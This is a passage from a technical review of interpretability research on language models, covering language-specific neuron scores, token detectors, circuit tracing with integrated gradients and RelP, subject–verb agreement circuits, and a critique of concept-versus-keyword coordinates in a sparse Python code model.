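Words that can be either a noun or a verb would provide a test. "She drove to" and "She has to" can both continue with "work", which is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. A researcher would measure how much each neuron contributes to the probability of "work" in both. A neuron that promotes the word itself should contribute equally, while a neuron for verbs should contribute only in the second. Both fragments end in "to", so a neuron that responds only to the last word would not pass as a verb neuron either. The earlier words still differ, so the test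 would need many pairs with varied wording. Saki Norouzi and colleagues did not run this test, and until someone does, the 5,228 neurons are best described as associated with the next word.

### Language-specific neurons

Researchers have also counted neurons for whole languages, often with a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they calculate the share of tokens in each language on which it is active. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy:

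H = −Σ q_k log q_k

where q_k is the rescaled share for language k. Entropy is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 2% of tokens in each of three other languages. The rescaled shares are 0.91 and three times 0.03, so H is about 0.40. A neuron that is equally active in all four has the maximum, log 4 ≈ 1.39.

A neuron that is active on one Hindi token in a million and on nothing else would have an entropy of zero, so researchers also require a minimum level of activity. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) sets this minimum at the 95th percentile of activation probabilities across all neurons and languages. A neuron counts for every language in which it exceeds the minimum, so it can count several times.

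Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the score to 21 languages in four models, keeping the lowest 1% to 5% of neurons. These are some of their counts for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B:

| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 3% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 3,723 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | 781 | 2,071 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |
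| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 1,966 | 3,803 |
| German | 284 | 1,065 | 1,965 |
| English | 61 | 116 | 151 |

The 1% threshold admits at most 4,588 neurons, but the counts for all 21 languages add up to 10,074, so each neuron is counted for at least two languages on average. The ranking of languages also depends on the threshold. Maltese has fewer specialised neurons than Chinese at 1% but more than twice as many at 5%. Comparisons between languages therefore need to include the threshold.

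English has by far the fewest specialised neurons, although about 95% of the model's training data is in English. This is probably because most neurons active on English are also active on other languages, which raises their entropy. The count of selective neurons can therefore be very low even for something the model does constantly and well.

Most of the language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. These neurons also affect the output. Gurgurov and colleagues asked the model simple questions in one language, set that language's neurons to zero, and added the average activations of another language's neurons. The model answered in the second language in 42% of cases with the 1% threshold and 55% with the 5% threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they studied isolated neurons and not the circuits these may belong to.

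The score picks out only neurons that are more active on a language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used a method that also finds neurons with other patterns of activity. The neurons that both methods selected had the strongest effect on the model's choice of language, so agreement between two scores may be a better sign of importance than a high count from either.

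In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the specialised neurons depend on a language's script, which is a strong surface cue. They selected neurons separately for the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard overlap between the two selections was typically below 0.3 for languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet. The romanised versions shared almost no neurons with English either. Shuffling the word order had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap with the original selection was often above 0.7.

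So most of the "Hindi neurons" are specific to Hindi in its usual script. Larger models could translate romanised text fairly well and still had little overlap, so the low overlap doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand romanised text. When Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of the neurons specific to native-script Hindi with their averages on English, the model switched to fluent English. An effect on the output is therefore no evidence that a neuron is independent of surface form.

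### Token detectors and the neurons of newer models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted neurons that respond to particular words. They studied the OPT models, an older family that uses the ReLU function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input. A neuron in these models is therefore either active or not. They called a neuron a token detector if it met two conditions:

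- between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations;
- it is active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens is present.

The tokens that activate a detector are usually variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same words with a space in front. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 token detectors. They are in the first half of the network, and each layer covers mostly different tokens from the layers before it. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together they cover over 10,000. More than 80% of the detectors make the model less likely to predict the token that activates them.

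In some early layers of this model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on the test data, and these inactive neurons cannot pass any test for a concept. If 70% of a layer's 14,336 neurons were inactive, the number expected to pass by chance at p < 0.001 would fall from 14 to about 4. Later layers may have higher counts partly because more of their neurons are active.

The profile of the OPT models does not apply directly to current models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies the neurons of 12 models with gated MLP blocks from their weights alone. A gated neuron has a gate vector, an up vector, and an output vector, which determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. If the up and output vectors point in similar directions, the neuron adds more of what it detects, and if they point in opposite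 directions, it removes what it detects. The paper calls these enrichment and depletion. When the gate vector points in a different direction, the enrichment or depletion is conditional on something else being present.

They counted two vectors as similar if the absolute value of their cosine was above 0.5. Random vectors with thousands of entries almost never pass this threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion.

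Voita and colleagues found early-layer neurons that suppress their own trigger, whereas depletion in the gated models occurs in late layers. The two studies use different definitions, so the contrast isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to assume that current models process words early and concepts later. The classes also describe only what a neuron reads and writes, not which concept is involved or which later units use the output.

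Neurons associated with particular kinds of word also appear in a network's last layer. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated each last-layer neuron in turn and measured how much the model's error on rare tokens changed. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of these neurons had an effect well above the trend for the rest. In *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), the same team found a similar group, about 1% of last-layer neurons, in larger models. No such group stood out for common tokens. The team examined only the last layer, so the results don't show that rare-token neurons are concentrated there.

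Unusually, the researchers in the second study also tested whether the neurons form a unit. The neurons' activations vary together more than those of random neurons, but the researchers conclude that they are not a separate module, partly because a measure of clustering was significantly higher than for random neurons in only one of five models. This is weak evidence against a module, since the measure was higher in all five, for example 0.39 compared with 0.17 in Pythia-1B. The evidence about attention is clearer, and suggests that rare tokens do not reach these neurons through a dedicated route. Removing a single attention head changed the neurons' activations about as much whether the researchers chose an influential head or a random one, while removing all the heads in a layer reduced the activations by 45% to 50%.

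### Interpreting a peak in the middle layers

A peak in the middle layers is not enough to show that neurons respond to a concept rather than a word. Detectors of single tokens are mostly in the early layers of the OPT models, but the strict definition of a token detector excludes many other neurons that respond to words. For example, a neuron that is active whenever `for` appeared earlier in the prompt responds only to that word, but it is not a token detector because it is active on many different tokens. Such a neuron needs attention to carry the information forward, so it is likely to appear after the first layer.

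Each layer adds to the residual stream, so unless some layer removes the information about the current token, a neuron in layer 16 can read it as easily as one in layer 2. Phrases and groups of related words take several steps to recognise, so detectors for these may well be most common in the middle layers. In the script study, the overlap between the neurons selected for native and romanised text rose in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, but it peaked at only about 0.3, so even there most of the selected neurons depended on the script.

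Profiles also differ between studies of similar concepts. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) used the entropy score to count neurons for grammatical case and gender, and found many in layer 2 and the last layers but few in between. Saki Norouzi and colleagues found the most neurons for word classes three quarters of the way through Llama-3-8B. The models, scores and categories all differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but there is no standard depth at which grammar appears. Even for one concept in one model, the peak layer may not be stable.

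Counting neurons with a stated threshold and a chance level for each layer can show where a model's activity distinguishes two sets of inputs, which helps researchers decide where to look. To learn about a concept from these counts, they have to include only neurons that respond to the concept when its word is absent and stay inactive when the word appears alone, as Wilam attempted for Python keywords in *CSP-Atlas*. To show that the neurons form a circuit, researchers have to intervene on the neurons and the connections between them.

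## Tracing a circuit by its effect on the output

Circuit tracing starts with something the model does and works backwards to the units that cause it, whereas scores and counts are used to find neurons that respond to a chosen concept. A common test case is subject–verb agreement, where a model should continue "The keys near the car" with "are" and "The key near the car" with "is". The procedure has five steps.

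1. Choose a behaviour and a metric for it. For agreement, the metric is usually a logit difference, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.
2. Pair each prompt x with a counterfactual x′ that differs only in what should change the answer, which here is the number of the subject.
3. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the metric. Researchers call this attribution.
4. Keep the highest-scoring units, and check on new prompts that they can produce the behaviour without the rest.
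5. Score the connections between these units in the same way.

Activation patching measures a unit's contribution directly by replacing its activation on x with its activation on x′ and rerunning the rest of the model. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) uses such patches to find which connections between components matter. Both methods are slow. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so patching each one at each position of a five-token prompt would take about 2.3 million runs. Newer methods estimate all the contributions at once from gradients.

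### Integrated gradients and RelP

The gradient of the metric m with respect to an activation v is the rate at which m changes when v changes slightly. Attribution patching, the estimate that needs the least compute, multiplies the gradient at x by the difference in activation between the two prompts, Δv = v(x) − v(x′).

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the metric does not change at a constant rate with the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on x and 0 on x′, and the metric rises by 1 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. Replacing 4 with 0 would lower the metric by 2.5, but attribution patching gives the neuron a score of 0 because the gradient at 4 is zero.

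Integrated gradients, which Saki Norouzi and colleagues used to find neurons for word classes, averages the gradient over n steps between the two activations:

IG(v) = Δv × (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v

The sum runs over i from 1 to n, and step i uses the gradient at the activation v(x′) + (i/n)Δv. With ten steps in the example, the gradient is 1 at six steps and 0 at the other four, so the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, close to the true value of 2.5. This method takes ten backward passes through the model instead of one.

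RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take the gradient through a locally linear stand-in for the model:

RelP(v) = Δv × ∂m_linear/∂v

The stand-in gives the same output as the model on x, but it treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor before each block. In the Swish function, it lets z vary but holds the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) at its current value. At z = 2, this factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by z gives 2.18, which is larger than the output. The stand-in's gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by z gives exactly the output, 1.76.

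Gated neurons need one more correction. A neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3 has an activation of about 5.3, and the stand-in would count the full 5.3 twice, once for the gate and once for the up value. RelP therefore halves both contributions. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, prove that the contributions then add up to the right total.

To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. They summed the scores over each block's entries before computing the correlations, so the result shows that RelP can find the right blocks, but not whether it can find the right neurons. The improvement for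 attention outputs was smaller.

Holding the attention weights constant also has a drawback. In the quotation-mark circuit of Gao and colleagues, the quote detector acts as a key, so it changes which tokens an attention head attends to. RelP would attribute none of the output to this effect, because the attention weights are fixed in the stand-in. Circuits that depend on finding the right earlier token may therefore appear smaller than they are.

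### Faithfulness and completeness

Attribution scores are estimates, so researchers test the chosen units by ablation in the original model. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation and measure the logit difference in four conditions: m(M) for the full model, m(C) with every unit outside the circuit at its average, m(M∖C) with the circuit's own units at their averages, and m(∅) with all units at their averages. Then

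Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

with each m averaged over the test prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.2, and 0.2 remains when all units are at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.90. If ablating the circuit leaves 0.4, completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

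Researchers need both numbers because a model may have a spare mechanism. If either of two groups of neurons can produce the right verb alone, a circuit that contains only one group has a faithfulness near 1. Its completeness is also near 1, which shows that the researcher has missed a mechanism.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues applied this procedure to four kinds of sentence.

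| Prompt | Correct verb | Counterfactual | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |

Each kind had 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 others for testing it. In Gemma 2 2B too, circuits were roughly a hundred times smaller when built from hidden-layer neurons instead of the block's output. With integrated gradients, these smaller circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

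Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so 200 nodes are about one in 11,000 of the possible nodes in a five-token prompt. The nodes include only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep working during the ablations, so the 200 nodes don't fully explain how the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb.

The method also worked without counterfactuals. When Arora and colleagues replaced v(x′) with zero in the formulas, RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This matters for ordinary text, where a researcher often has no matched pair.

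A connection's score is the part of the target neuron's contribution to the metric that comes from the source neuron. If the source supplies 1 of the target's activation of 4, and the target contributes 0.6 to the metric, the connection scores 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. The top 1,000 neurons had up to 500,000 candidate connections between them, and a circuit with about 100,000 of these reached a faithfulness of over 80%. Counting only direct connections worked better than also counting routes through neurons in between, and better than integrated gradients.

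Although the list of neurons is short, the circuit has a hundred thousand connections, far too many for a person to read. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same team traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Texas" is not in the question, so the model may have to work it out as an intermediate step. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits, then removed 12 neurons that are active on everything, which left 257. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, written earlier by an automatic system, and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas,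 "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the six "state" neurons did not change the top answer.

One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, steering it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

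These experiments are good evidence that some neurons carry the intermediate step. They are weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the team left 234 of the 257 neurons unexamined and took the six groups from an earlier study of another model. Steering random groups from the 234 would show how much the effects of steering the chosen neurons differ from those of steering the others.

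The question doesn't contain the word "Texas", so the Texas neurons can't be responding to that word, but they could be responding to "Dallas". One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un", so the labels are imprecise. A useful control would be to ask about the city where President Kennedy was shot, without naming Dallas. A neuron for Texas should still be active, but a neuron for the word "Dallas" should not be, unless the model first works out the name of the city.

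### Does ranking always find something?

A sceptic could object here, as with the word-class neurons in Llama-3-8B, that units chosen for their estimated influence will be influential even if they are otherwise arbitrary.

Comparing the selection with random units answers only part of this objection. On a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues measure how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. Random selection scored 0.74, while RelP and an older method based on ordinary gradients both scored 0.08. Ranking by gradient therefore finds influential components, which the sceptic already grants.

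The more informative comparison applies the same ranking to different units. Circuits made of entries of an MLP block's output need about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons in its hidden layer, so the ranking alone can't explain why the neuron circuits are small. Something about hidden-layer neurons makes them suitable units for this behaviour. High faithfulness is also a stricter requirement than influence, because the selected neurons have to restore the logit difference on new prompts while the rest are at their averages. Neither comparison shows what the neurons respond to.

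### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers trace circuits through SAE features instead of neurons. Others use transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input. Tracing through neurons requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. With learned features, the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction enters the circuit as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

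Part of a model's behaviour can run through the error, the part of its activations that the features do not capture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted performance. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a library for tracing transcoder features. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow comes from error nodes. Their method also holds attention weights constant, so it often misses features that direct attention.

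The evidence is mixed on whether circuits made of features are smaller than circuits made of neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This difference is weaker evidence for features than it appears, because the 1,500 were probably entries of the MLP output rather than hidden-layer neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark, and Arora and colleagues point out that previous comparisons used such entries. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used hidden-layer neurons and found that only 18 of them and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal along one route through Pythia-1B.

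Learned features have a stronger advantage in discovery because they can reveal distinctions nobody thought to look for. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, searched Pythia-70M for features that encode singular and plural. One feature marked plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than plurals in general. The model used another feature to produce plural verbs, but only when other words separated the subject from the verb. A researcher who scored neurons for "plural" would probably have missed both distinctions.

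Tracing neurons by their effect can also turn up unexpected units, but someone still has to work out what they do, and automatic descriptions are often a poor guide. Arora and colleagues traced sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found a neuron that contributes when the answer ends in 7, although its automatic description mentions years in discussions of US presidents. They found its role only because they had labelled each sum by its last digit and used AUROC to score how well each neuron's contribution separated the labels. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. When they labelled the sums by their remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter in base ten, every neuron scored between about 0.4 and 0.6.

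Neurons and learned features can give similar answers. Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with transcoder features and also found a group for Texas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original value. "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. Neurons now seem the better starting point for studying a known behaviour with good matched pairs, since they take less compute and leave nothing out. Learned features are still better for exploring what distinctions a model makes.

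### Faithfulness depends on the contrast

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model on a chosen set of prompts, using a chosen metric and with everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen averages. Anything that stays the same across the prompts can be missing from the circuit without lowering the score. For example, some neurons may detect that a verb comes next and be equally active after "The key near the car" and "The keys near the car". Fixing them at their averages changes nothing, so they are not part of a circuit for the difference between "is" and "are", even though they are essential for producing a verb.

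The choice of verbs matters in the same way. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that a metric with only one verb pair, such as "is" and "are" or "has" and "have", can mix up number with tense, so they use many pairs.

As with scoring, a circuit found by comparing a `for` loop with an assignment may depend on the keyword. Comparing the loop with a comprehension would give a different circuit, and both circuits could be perfectly faithful.

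The agreement circuits have this weakness, because the singular and plural subjects mostly differ by a plural ending. Imagine one circuit that responds to nouns ending in "s" and another that responds to plural nouns:

| Subject | Ending circuit predicts | Number circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The key | is | is |
| The keys | are | are |
| The children | is | are |
| The bus | are | is |

The two circuits make the same predictions on "key" and "keys", so both could score 0.90 in the earlier example. On "children", the full model might still have a logit difference of 4.2 in favour of "are", while the ending circuit gives only 0.6. Its faithfulness would then be 0.4 / 4 = 0.10.

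The sentences with two nouns rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the circuit responds to any "s" in the prompt. In "The athlete that the managers like", such a circuit would produce the wrong verb, because the noun ending in "s" is not the subject and the correct verb is "does". But a circuit that finds the subject and then checks its ending would still produce the correct one.

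The term "ending" also needs care, because the model may never receive the ending separately. Yao and colleagues used only nouns that are a single token in both forms, so "keys" arrives as one vector rather than as "key" plus "s". A model can still learn which tokens end in "s", or it can learn token by token which nouns are plural. Learning each noun's number is a legitimate way to handle grammar, since English speakers also have to memorise that "children" is plural. Researchers need to test whether the circuit groups nouns by number or by spelling.

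A circuit can be faithful without showing how the model recognizes a plural noun. In the circuit that Yao and colleagues found, ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, and about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that are not nouns. An attention head carries the signal to the last token, where eight more neurons adjust the choice of verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the counterfactual sentence had 83% of the effect of swapping the noun itself, and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. But Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP block, because ablating it damages the model in general. They suggest that this block may construct the number signal that the circuit carries. If so, the model has already classified "keys" as plural, by its spelling or otherwise, before the circuit begins.

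### Testing nouns without a plural ending

Three kinds of noun would separate number from spelling:

- irregular plurals, such as "men", "children" and "geese";
- singular nouns that end in "s", such as "bus" and "lens";
- nouns with the same form in both numbers, such as "sheep" and "deer".

A researcher would find the circuit using regular nouns and confirm that the full model produces the right verb for nouns like "children" and "bus". They would then measure the circuit's faithfulness on these nouns without changing its units. High scores would show that the circuit does not depend on the "-s" ending.

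"Sheep" is a harder test because the number has to come from another word, as in "one sheep" and "two sheep". A low score could mean that the circuit depends on spelling, or that the model uses a separate route when the noun alone doesn't determine the number. Solinsky and Pakhomov expect that "deer" in "one deer" may need a different feature for this reason. Varying the other word between "two", "many" and "these" would prevent any one of them from becoming a new cue.

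Some evidence suggests that the units respond to more than a word's ending. One neuron in the Llama circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" responds to plural subjects including "they", which has no plural ending. Another responds to English plurals such as "EVs" and to a Russian plural adjective, though that adjective has its own plural ending. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traced the grammatical number of words such as "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero made all the plural modifiers less likely but had little effect on modifiers that don't express number.

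Solinsky and Pakhomov report the closest result to the proposed test. When they removed the plural features from plural subjects, Pythia-70M produced singular verbs. Their prompts include an irregular plural, in "the men in the park". The feature that marks "children" is already present in the token's embedding, which suggests that the model groups at least some irregular plurals by number. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, this is evidence about SAE features, and they did not set out to compare regular and irregular nouns.

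Other studies have the materials for such a comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) treats regular and irregular plurals as separate tasks, but it tests agreement between a noun and a word such as "these" rather than between a subject and its verb. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) trains embeddings for an invented noun from sentences such as "One [wug]" and "Several [wugs]". The model never processes the noun's spelling, so any number information in the embedding must come from context. Running an agreement circuit on such nouns would be an even cleaner test than running it on "children".

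Yao and colleagues report that their circuit also works on new subjects and verbs, but that result would answer the question only if the new subjects included enough irregular plurals to score separately. No one seems to have found a circuit on regular plurals and then measured its faithfulness on irregular ones yet.

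## Showing the keyword without the concept

A word is easier to separate from a concept in program code than in English, because a parser can determine whether `for` begins a loop or is part of a string. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* uses this distinction to sort the units of a small code model into those that respond to a construct and those that also respond to its keyword alone. These units, which the paper calls "neurons", are entries of an MLP block's output, so "coordinates" is a more accurate name.

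### The model and the 106 constructs

The model is one of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. The model card, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4 billion parameters. In each of the eight layers, the MLP block adds a vector of 2,048 coordinates to the residual stream. In most steps of the computation, these models generally keep only the largest quarter of the values by absolute value and set the rest to zero. Only about 512 coordinates can therefore be nonzero at any token, so it makes sense to ask whether a coordinate is on or off.

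The sparse models are a favourable case for this kind of work, but most of their parts are still hard to describe briefly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and had a language model describe the tokens where the predictions changed. In a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

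Wilam studied 106 constructs. Of these, 43 are types of syntax that Python's parser labels, such as a `for` loop, an import or an assignment, and 63 are built-in objects such as `len`, `print` and `ValueError`. Each prompt combines one construct of each kind, for example a `for` loop over a `list`. A program generated 50 variations for each of the 1,276 pairs, or 63,800 prompts in total, by changing the variable names, the surrounding code and whether the code was inside a function or class.

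Wilam describes the 1,276 pairs as every possible combination, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so fewer than half of the combinations have prompts. On average, a syntax construct has about 30 partners instead of 63. The method keeps only coordinates that are active with every partner, so the test is easier when a construct has few partners, and its set may end up larger.

### From activations to one set per construct

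The extraction has four steps.

1. Run each prompt through the model once and record the MLP output at the last token in every layer.
2. Count a coordinate as active if its absolute value is above a threshold ε.
3. For each pair, keep the coordinates that are active on at least a share C of its 50 prompts.
4. For each construct, keep only the coordinates that passed with every partner.

Suppose the third step leaves coordinates 12, 80 and 305 for loops over a `list`, 12, 80 and 911 for loops over a `dict`, and 12, 80 and 1500 for loops over a `range`. The fourth step leaves 12 and 80. Wilam calls this set of coordinates a universal circuit, although it includes no connections between them.

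Wilam repeated the extraction with ε at 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 and C at 20%, 50% and 80%. All 106 constructs had a nonempty set at all nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for each construct, because random sets would have almost no members in common. Wilam is right about random sets. If each of the 2,048 coordinates were active with probability 1/4, independently for each of 30 partners, the expected number active for all 30 would be 2,048 × (1/4)³⁰, which is practically zero.

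But real activations are not independent. A single coordinate active on all Python code would remain in every intersection and give all 106 constructs a nonempty set. Intersecting 30 pairs drawn at random from different constructs would give a fairer chance level. If the result were nearly as large as the set for `for`, most of that set would be unrelated to loops.

### Five places to put a keyword

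The control prompts contain the keyword but not the construct. Wilam put each keyword in five kinds of place:

| Place | Example for `break` |
|---|---|
| String | `msg = "for break results"` |
| Comment | `x = 42 # break` |
| Identifier | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| Dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| Printed string | `print("break time")` |

There are 50 control prompts for each of 58 constructs (24 syntax constructs and 34 built-in objects). A program checked that every prompt is valid Python, that the parser does not find the construct in it, and that the keyword appears among its tokens. The last check matters because a tokenizer could split `breakdown` without producing a `break` token, and the prompt would then not control for sensitivity to the keyword.

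Another 19 syntax constructs, including assignments and list comprehensions, have no keyword of their own, but their sets could still reflect specific tokens rather than the concept. A list comprehension always contains square brackets, `for` and `in`, and a coordinate could respond to any of them. Wilam's conclusion that the sets for these constructs must reflect the concept therefore does not follow.

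The five places also do not rule out every other explanation. None of them uses `for` in a comprehension, where it is a working keyword but does not begin a loop statement. Wilam concedes that the list leaves out some cases, including docstrings, type annotations and f-strings (strings with embedded code). Python allows `break` only inside a loop, so every prompt with a real `break` contains a loop, but none of the five examples does. A coordinate that detects loops would therefore look specific to `break`. Adding loops without a `break` to the controls would reveal that it responds to loops in general.

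### Concept-only, shared and token-only

Let A be a construct's set from the intersection, and let B be the set of coordinates that pass the same threshold and consistency filter on its control prompts. In each layer, the two sets divide the coordinates into three groups:

- concept-only, A \ B: in A but not in B;
- shared, A ∩ B: in both;
- token-only, B \ A: in B but not in A.

The concept fraction is the share of A that is concept-only:

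concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

where the bars give the number of members. Suppose A for `import` contains coordinates 12, 80, 305, 911 and 1500, and B contains 80, 911 and 1720. Coordinates 12, 305 and 1500 are concept-only, 80 and 911 are shared, and 1720 is token-only. The concept fraction is 3/5, or 60%. Token-only coordinates do not affect it.

Wilam divides the 58 constructs into three groups. Six are single-statement keywords: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. The other 18 syntax constructs include `for`, `while`, `if` and `return`, and the 34 built-in objects form the last group. With ε at 0.001 and C at 80%, the average concept fractions by layer, in per cent, are:

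| Layer | Single-statement keywords | Other syntax keywords | Built-in objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

In layer 1, the second of the eight, almost every coordinate in A also responds to the control prompts. For the single-statement keywords, the fraction of shared coordinates is lowest in layer 5, at about 70%. For the other keywords, it never falls below 90%. At this threshold, most of the coordinates the method finds for a construct therefore do not distinguish it from its keyword.

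According to Wilam, the six lead because they are atomic, meaning they need no nested body. Their concept-only sets also resemble one another. When all 106 constructs were clustered into four groups, the six fell into the same group in layer 3 but were spread over at least two groups in later layers, including layer 5. The atomic classification is questionable, because `return` needs no nested body either.

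The low values for built-in objects are partly a result of the method. To stay in the set for `print`, a coordinate has to be active whether `print` appears in a loop, a function or a class. Wilam acknowledges that this requirement removes the role `print` plays in any of these contexts and leaves mainly the response to the token.

Averaged over all layers, the concept fractions at the nine settings are as follows, with syntax keywords before the slash and built-in objects after it:

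| ε | C = 20% | C = 50% | C = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 8.3 / 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 / 1.5 | 8.5 / 1.5 | 8.5 / 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 / 0.5 | 9.9 / 0.5 | 9.8 / 0.3 |

Syntax keywords are ahead at all nine settings, by a factor of 3 to 33. This is the most robust result in the study, but the settings amount to fewer than nine independent checks because changing C makes almost no difference at the two higher thresholds.

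### Ten coordinates out of sixteen

The study's most prominent number is that concept-only coordinates make up as much as 62.5% of a construct's most active units. It comes from layer 5 with ε at 0.5 and C at 80%:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Total | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement keywords (6) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Other syntax keywords (18) | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
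| Built-in objects (34) | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

These totals cover all the constructs in a group, so a single-statement keyword has fewer than three coordinates on average and a built-in object has about one. If one of the ten concept-only coordinates became shared, the fraction for single-statement keywords would fall to 9/16, or 56%, which is below the fraction for the other keywords.

The ten may include repeats, because a coordinate is counted once for each construct it belongs to. With six constructs, as few as two coordinates could produce the total. Some double counting is likely because the six constructs' sets resemble one another.

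Layer 5 is also exceptional. Its concept fraction for the 24 syntax keywords together is 42/71, or 59%. The average over all eight layers at this setting is 9.8%, so the other seven must average roughly 3%.

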